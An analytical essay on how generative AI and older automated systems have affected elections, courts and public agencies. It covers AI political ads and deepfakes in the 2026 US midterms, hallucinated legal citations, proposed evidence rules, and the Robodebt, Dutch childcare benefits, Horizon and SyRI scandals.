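Political parties and candidates used AI openly and on a large scale in the US midterms of November 2026. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. It had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its count for 2026 rose through the year as follows.

| Date of the count | AI-made ads identified | Estimated spending on them |
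|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |

After the election, the journalism institute Poynter reported that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, and that 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Spending on all ads had already passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI ads made up less than 3 percent of ad spending.

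The researchers find these ads through disclaimers, news reports, a commercial tracking firm and their own coders. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that this method certainly misses some, because it is often hard to tell whether an ad used AI. The spending total therefore understates how much went into AI ads. But it overstates how much went into deepfakes, because *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that AI may supply anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness.

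Some of the ads were clearly deepfakes. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared to call "radicalised white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that Talarico never filmed it. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, later ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico publicly accused his opponents of lying.

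Unlike the New Hampshire calls, these fakes carried the names of the campaigns behind them, so Talarico knew whom to answer. Viewers had less help in telling that the footage was fake. No federal law requires a disclaimer, and *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026), by two of the Wesleyan project's directors, attributes the many ads without disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. In the September count, 69 percent of the AI ads had no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78 percent of the spending.

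Talarico won, as did Democrats in many other places, including states that had long seemed unwinnable for them. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

The party that bought most of the AI ads did badly, which rules out the idea that such ads can win an election on their own. The result is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if voters resented them. Over two weeks in September and October, advertisers spent $96 million on the Texas race, and only 27 percent of it supported the Democrat, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Paxton lost despite this advantage, but that doesn't show that political advertising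 never works.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter *Transformer*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI as a political issue, including data centres and job losses, did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The analysis did not examine AI-made campaign material, so it is not evidence about deepfakes.

The polls on that issue seem to conflict, but they asked different questions. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a national poll that asked voters to name the most important issue for their vote themselves. Less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres, and most named something else, such as the economy. An NBC exit poll quoted in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) asked how much AI mattered, and 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. A voter can give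 that answer while caring more about prices. Voters decided directly on data centres in 41 local ballot measures, and the industry lost 40 of them. Voters could therefore still use these elections as a check on the AI industry, whatever effect AI-made ads had.

### Why trust is harder to measure than votes

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, worries less about who wins than about voters giving up on facts. He told Rogelberg that people are tempted to say "I don't know what to believe anymore" and then believe nothing. If they do, AI fakes could weaken elections without helping any candidate, because voters would ignore genuine evidence too.

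Election results would hardly show whether AI fakes reduce trust, because distrust can affect both parties' supporters about equally and may build up over several elections. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that fakes do or don't reduce trust. If they do, the analyst expects an 85 percent chance of seeing no obvious sign of it after one election. If they don't, the chance is 95 percent rather than 100, because something else might look like a sign. After an election with no obvious sign, the probability that fakes reduce trust falls from 50 percent to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95), or about 47 percent. One such election is therefore weak evidence that fakes don't reduce trust, but many in a row would add up.

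Opinion polls don't settle whether deepfakes have reduced trust in elections, because that trust depends heavily on who won. Pew Research Center found that 21 percent of Trump's voters thought the 2020 US election, which he lost, had been run well, compared with 93 percent for the 2024 election, which he won. Any effect of deepfakes would be tiny compared with that swing, and Republicans' trust may well fall after the 2026 result for reasons unrelated to AI.

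Researchers could get better data by surveying the same people before, during and after a campaign and recording which ads they saw. If 60 percent of people trust elections, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between those who saw AI fakes and those who didn't, and about 38,000 in each group to detect a difference of one point. People who see many political ads also differ in other ways from those who see few, so the fairest comparison would be between similar households in neighbouring television markets where campaigns bought different amounts of AI advertising.

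The surveys should test belief as well as ask about trust. Researchers could show people a mix of real and forged clips and count how many real ones they reject. Scepticism is helping voters if they get better at spotting fakes and still believe real clips. If they reject both more often, Ridout's fear is coming true, and the politicians with the most to hide will benefit.

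## What generative AI has done in courts and agencies so far

AI's mistakes are easier to study in courts than in elections, because a judge who finds one usually describes it in a written decision. AI can impair a court by supplying false law or false evidence, or by producing more material than judges and clerks can read. Of these problems, false law is by far the best documented.

### Invented cases

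Language models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist, with plausible names, dates and quotations. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting rulings on filings like this one in April 2025. He had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

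He finds them through referrals, searches and automated extraction. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had invented, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many entries record a warning rather than a punishment. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October, only 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. Where those entries gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

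Charlotin's quarterly count of decisions fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, but part of it may only reflect a delay in finding decisions. If the quarterly counts are based on the date of each decision, about 940 of the 2,334 decisions date from before 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of those decisions later. He will probably find more from the autumn of 2026 too.

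Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem, because they turn up in few cases compared with the amount of litigation. The database can't show whether he is right, since it misses every fake citation that nobody noticed. Judges sometimes miss them. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court found that a trial judge in a divorce case had signed an order that relied on non-existent decisions. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order. The appeals court cancelled it and fined the lawyer $2,500, but only because the wife appealed.

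Checking whether a cited case exists is now quick and free. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a tool from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its records. The tool can't determine whether a real case supports the argument. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Those rates are probably out of date, but a court still has to read the cited case to catch the errors that remain.

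Invented law matters most for checks on power when one side is the state. England's leading judgment on the problem, *Ayinde* (June 2025), began with a homeless man's claim against the London borough of Haringey, which had not given him temporary housing. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that the council's lawyers couldn't find, because they didn't exist. The High Court considered it together with a claim against a Qatari bank, in which 18 of 45 cited cases were invented. The solicitor in that claim had relied on research the client did with AI.

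The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt of court proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. They also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps. The errors continued, and the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October 2026. Many of the people responsible represent themselves, so no professional body can discipline them.

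Prosecutors have made the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026, and that two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Charlotin's database also includes a prosecutor in California. Someone caught the error in these cases, but a defendant without a lawyer is unlikely to notice that a prosecutor's precedent is false.

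### AI in judges' own drafts

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers found serious errors in them. In New Jersey, Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a drug company's shareholders. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

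The judges explained what had happened only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them both about AI. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate, who had earlier blamed clerical error, replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

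The Mississippi case matters more for checks on power because the court was restraining a government. A flawed order gives that government a reason to question the court's competence, and perhaps an excuse to delay obeying. The state's lawyers asked Judge Wingate to explain the errors. He replaced the order, and in August he blocked parts of the law for longer.

Lawyers on the losing side have a strong reason to check a ruling, and they pointed out these errors within days in Mississippi and after about three weeks in New Jersey. This protection is weaker when the losing side has no lawyer, or when the judge's clerk and the lawyers on both sides all rely on the same model. Grassley's questions were a different kind of check, because without them the public might never have learned that AI was involved.

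### Forged evidence and disowned evidence

The clearest case of AI-generated evidence in a US court is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted a video that seemed to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was flat, her face was fuzzy and her expressions repeated. The phone that the plaintiffs said had recorded the video was also too old to run the software listed in the file's metadata. In September 2025 Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had knowingly submitted fabricated evidence, and she dismissed the case permanently.

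That video was crude enough that a judge could spot the signs of forgery without special equipment. Current tools make much better fakes, so *Mendones* is weak evidence of how a court would deal with a careful forgery.

Known cases of deepfakes in court remain rare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that 15 of 931 US judges surveyed, or about 1.6 percent, had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey couldn't count fakes that everyone in the courtroom believed.

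Courts have also had to deal with lawyers who call genuine recordings fake, a form of the liar's dividend. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash declined to confirm that recordings of Elon Musk talking about the company's self-driving software were authentic, arguing that famous people are often targets of deepfakes. The judge found the argument deeply troubling because it would let any well-known person avoid responsibility for their public statements. She ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the recorded statements.

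Lawyers for a public authority have tried something similar without mentioning AI. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a verdict because defence counsel had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) uses the case to argue that judges can already stop such claims. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence.

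The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes, 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. At present, a recording can usually go to the jury if there is enough evidence for a reasonable person to think it genuine, such as testimony from someone who was there. Under the draft, a party that claims a recording is AI-generated would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. If it did, the other side would have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

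Suppose a woman films police officers beating her brother and the city says the video is a deepfake. The draft would protect her from a bare accusation by requiring the city to offer some evidence before the judge looked into it. But if the city hired an expert who found something odd in the file, she might need her own expert, whom she may not be able to afford. While the draft would make it harder to use forged videos against the police, it could also make it more expensive to use genuine ones.

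The committee decided in May 2026 that it did not need the deepfake rule yet, because courts had seen so few examples. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, however, has drafted rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, Wilbur reported in November in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

Fear of deepfakes can also reduce scrutiny of the courts. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the US federal judiciary's policymaking body cited deepfakes in opposing two bills that would bring cameras into federal courtrooms. The judiciary already opposed the idea, so deepfakes may not have changed its position, but they gave it another argument against letting the public watch trials on camera.

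### The stalled rule on machine evidence

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine. It would apply, for example, if a police officer ran a photograph through a facial recognition program and told the jury that it matched the defendant. A human expert who made the match would have to show under Rule 702 that the method was reliable. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to an officer who only ran the program, and the defence can't cross-examine the program.

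Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring the same proof of reliability for the machine's output. The judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Civil liberties lawyers and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters saw no problem yet. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

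The committee then rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, and would require notice to the other side before trial. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, judges should usually find it unreliable. But an expert could still establish its reliability by showing how developers trained the system and that it makes few errors. The rule would partly address the problem of unauditable authority, at least when the government wants to use an AI system's conclusion at a trial.

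The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee declined to advance it on 7 May 2026, and in June the body above it sent it back for more study, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. The redraft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether it needed the two AI rules, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly toward shelving the project.

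Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. According to an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School thinks existing rules mostly work, including against AI forgeries. He sees a gap only when a non-expert reports an AI system's output. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin seeks a solution in the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the original speaker.

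### More filings and more comments

AI makes it easier to write to a court or an agency, whether or not the writer has a good case. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in Charlotin's database, or 59 percent. This doesn't show that they use AI more carelessly than lawyers do, since a 2015 study by the National Center for State Courts found that at least one side had no lawyer in about three quarters of the civil cases it examined. It also doesn't show that AI has led more people to sue, because the database counts mistakes, not lawsuits. To find out whether it has, a researcher would have to compare how filings with and without lawyers changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, preferably in similar courts with different rules on AI.

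Even a modest increase in filings could slow a court down. Suppose a tribunal receives and decides 10,000 cases a year. If filings rise to 11,000 and the tribunal gets no more staff, the backlog grows by 1,000 cases a year, and after five years a new case waits an extra six months. False citations add to the work on each case, and Bloomberg Law reported that judges have complained that they distract from the merits.

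The evidence of AI-written text is better for public consultations. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme. He submitted them through the official website, and they made up more than half of all comments received. People who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

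More recently, a real campaign sent Southern California's air quality agency more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to cut pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. The comments came through a platform that advertised its use of AI. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, a few replied that they had not written anything. The agency's board voted 7 to 5 against the rules in June 2025. The comments may have influenced the vote, but the gas industry and many local officials also opposed the rules, so the vote alone doesn't show how much the comments mattered.

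People can flood an agency with fake comments without using a language model. In 2017 the FCC received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used ordinary software to send more than 7 million of them under invented names.

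The records requests that burdened Maricopa County after the 2020 election followed the same pattern. The county, which includes Phoenix, was at the centre of false claims that the election was stolen from Donald Trump. Activists asked election offices there and across the country for ballots, emails and machine records. In August 2022 the businessman Mike Lindell urged his followers to request "cast vote records", which list the choices on each ballot, and many sent the same letter.

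When an overworked office receives many requests for the same document, it can publish the document once and send everyone the link. AI could be used to write requests for slightly different things, which the office would have to answer separately. This variation is the main thing AI adds to the congested bureaucracy that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, and it would also weaken older defences such as software that groups identical comments.

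Agencies have other defences. US regulators must answer the important points that comments raise but are not supposed to count comments as votes, so they can answer a thousand versions of one argument once. AI can also help officials read the comments. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the tool identified almost the same themes as officials had.

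More filings can also mean more people are using their rights. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. In 2025, NBC News reported that a tenant in Long Beach, California, lost an eviction case before a jury, then used ChatGPT and Perplexity to prepare her own appeal and won. A court that discouraged AI use to limit its caseload would deter appeals like hers as well as weak ones.

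### Whether courts have lost any power

After each of these cases, courts could still rule against governments. A court blocked the Mississippi law again within a month, the English High Court could still hear claims against councils, and US appeals courts could still overturn orders based on invented law. Judges and clerks lost time, and some litigants lost money or their whole case.

AI errors have therefore led to wrong rulings, in Georgia and in the two withdrawn federal decisions. So far, it has only been argued that wrong rulings could leave courts unable to restrain a government. This might happen if a backlog kept courts from hearing urgent challenges to official decisions, or if a government used a court's AI errors as an excuse to ignore the court.

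Other countries may not correct AI errors in court as reliably as the United States does. Most known cases come from US courts, where records are unusually accessible and lawyers have a financial reason to expose an opponent's mistakes. A country with secretive courts and few independent lawyers could have just as many AI errors but almost no entries in Charlotin's database.

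## Three computer scandals and the courts that were slow to stop them

In the AI cases that courts have handled so far, somebody usually found the mistake within weeks. Older government software has sometimes done harm for years while people complained about it to courts and tribunals. The most fully documented examples come from Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. None involved advanced AI, and the Australian scheme used little more than basic arithmetic. But official inquiries have traced all three from the original fault to the compensation, which nobody can yet do for an AI failure.

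### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010. The benefit a person could claim each fortnight depended on her earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only her earnings for the year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income she had declared, the system calculated a debt.

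A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully declares no income and receives 13 × $500 = $6,500. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. She owes nothing. But the system averages her $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which puts her income at $1,000 in each fortnight when she was out of work. At that income, her benefit would have been only $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850.

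She could dispute the bill by producing payslips, but these might be several years old and come from an employer that had since closed. If she couldn't find them, or never saw the letter, she had to pay. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but they usually looked for better evidence first and carried out about 20,000 reviews a year. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week.

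Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. The next year's cabinet proposal did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and a royal commission later found the proposal misleading, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales. The scheme drew heavy public criticism at the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. Ministers maintained that the scheme was lawful and that it recovered money people owed. The commission found that when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the departments misled his office about their legal advice.

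The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, could have ended the scheme much earlier. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt. He and other members ruled the same way in later cases. The department complied in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

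The tribunal's structure made this easy. Its first tier heard welfare cases in private, did not publish its decisions and could not bind the department in other cases. An appeal to the second tier would have made the argument public, and a further appeal could have taken it to the Federal Court, whose rulings bind the department. But claimants who won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to, so it could keep losing cases without creating a precedent.

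The rulings did not reliably reach senior officials either. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that her staff of 400 could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She had also not read the 2014 legal advice.

Victoria Legal Aid brought the cases that ended Robodebt. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. The government also dropped most of the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund. Her case continued because she claimed interest on that money. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and the Federal Court declared it so.

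By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people had killed themselves while the government pursued them for false debts. A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement worth about A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as SBS noted.

In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government agreed that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court did. It accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In October 2024, a new tribunal replaced the old one. It has a panel that can settle important questions for later cases. Welfare advocates quoted in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* complained that other reforms had stalled.

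Personal accountability has taken even longer. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred individuals to other bodies for investigation. After the chapter's release in March 2026, the socialist news site WSWS (2026) reported that those referred were five public servants and Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister. A referral does not establish wrongdoing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

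Working parents in the Netherlands can receive a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to decide whose applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so it could repeat any bias in those judgements. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that applications with the highest risk scores went to an official, who received no explanation of the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory.

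The model's contribution to the harm is hard to estimate. It only selected people for checks, and officials also chose families in other ways, such as by investigating all the customers of a childminding agency they suspected of fraud. The penalty for failing a check ruined families. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the state paid €10,000, and a mother could document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under the authority's reading of the law, she would have had to repay the whole €10,000 because €500 was undocumented. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, and those parents could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

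Parents appealed, and for years they mostly lost. The highest court for these cases, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, held that the statute required full repayment and did not allow judges to consider whether the result was fair. Lower courts generally followed it. Judges also worked from files selected by the tax authority, which in some cases had left out documents that would have helped the parents. Some families who later asked for their complete files received pages that officials had blacked out almost entirely.

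Most of the pressure that changed this came from outside the courts. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families in August 2017. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of them, kept bringing cases. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws forced the release of more documents.

On 23 October 2019 the Division changed its interpretation. Parents could now keep the allowance for costs they had paid, and the tax authority had to consider whether full recovery would be disproportionate. Parliament had not amended the relevant provisions in the meantime, so the judges could have chosen the milder reading all along.

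A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the administrative courts along with ministers, officials and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister. In November 2021 the Division published a review of its own rulings, acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long, and apologised. Few courts have examined their own mistakes so openly, but the review came two years after the judges had abandoned that interpretation. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

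### Horizon

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, generally had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. Suppose a fault made Horizon record a £4,000 cash deposit twice. The accounts would then show £4,000 more in the till than the branch had received. The subpostmaster could pay the difference herself, or sign accounts she knew to be wrong so that the branch could open the next day. If she signed, the Post Office could prosecute her for false accounting.

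More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Thousands of others paid for losses that had never happened. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

For years the Post Office insisted that Horizon was robust and that Fujitsu could not change branch accounts remotely. Many subpostmasters recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such problems. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting but did not disclose Clarke's advice to the people who had been convicted.

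The criminal courts missed the problem partly because they seldom had to examine the software. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim was also the investigator and the prosecutor. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge. Seema Misra did contest the evidence. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records and argued that the trial was unfair without them, but judges let the trial go ahead. The jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

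A civil case finally allowed experts to examine Horizon, because 555 subpostmasters sued together and could pay for them. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that earlier versions of Horizon had not been reliable and that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but most of it went on legal costs. Lord Beamish, who has long campaigned for them, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

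During the case, the Post Office also tried to have Fraser removed for bias. Fraser refused to step aside, and Sir Peter Coulson, an appeal judge, rejected the Post Office's appeal. The dispute was still going in November 2026, when Rose (2026) reported in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* that Coulson had kept silent about a suggestion that he supported Fraser out of friendship. Judges cannot easily defend themselves in public when a powerful litigant's supporters question their motives.

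In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the prosecutions were an abuse of the court's process because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon or disclose what it knew. Hundreds of others still had to appeal one by one, and many were too old, ill or distrustful to try. After a television drama in January 2024 made the scandal a national issue, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May. Scotland passed a similar law.

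The Act corrected in a day what the courts would have needed years to correct. It also set an uncomfortable precedent, because a legislature had overruled criminal courts in hundreds of cases without looking at each one, and ministers accepted that it might clear some guilty people. The Act was an encroachment in O'Donnell's sense. It cleared innocent people whom the courts had failed, but another government with worse motives could cite it as a precedent.

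### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required the prosecution to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on dropping this requirement, which had become a burden because computers produced so much routine evidence. The Post Office's criminal law division responded to the consultation, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the older presumption about mechanical instruments applied again just as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

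A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A subpostmaster, for example, would have needed Fujitsu's error logs to justify a request for those same logs.

Section 69 would have given defence lawyers an argument, but it might not have prevented the scandal. In 1993 the House of Lords had ruled, in a shoplifting case, that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could testify that they were operating properly. The Post Office might have satisfied the old rule in the same way, by calling a manager or its Fujitsu expert. The rule also would not have helped defendants who pleaded guilty. The failure to disclose known bugs did more damage than the presumption, although the presumption meant that judges had less reason to ask about them.

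Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed to change the law only for evidence that software generates, including AI, and not for evidence that a device merely records, according to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Almost a year after the deadline for replies, it had not announced a new rule. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would make computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The prosecution would have to prove reliability only when there was a real dispute.

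Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister, Baroness Levitt, had written to him about other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict procedure for authentication. He noted that criminal justice had not come to a halt in any of them. But Levitt preferred to change the rules of court procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

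The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, took up the question in May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer was working. The concern is reasonable, since almost every trial now includes phone records, camera footage or a database printout. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had debated the bill. Those changes concern existing statutory rules on hearsay, one of which expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set, so even if they take effect, they will improve procedure without abolishing the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay.

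The Post Office has continued to defend old convictions. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which also had faults. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to compensate Capture victims. In June, an influential group told the Post Office that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

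Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations in August 2025 that the courts service for England and Wales had covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear.

### The ruling that stopped SyRI

A Dutch court acted much faster against another system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from several government bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Ministry officials devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it, according to Dutch News' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The local authorities directed it mainly at poor neighbourhoods.

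Civil rights groups and a trade union federation were among those who sued the state in 2018. The government refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But because of the state's secrecy, neither judges nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked, so the court could not find the intrusion justified. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

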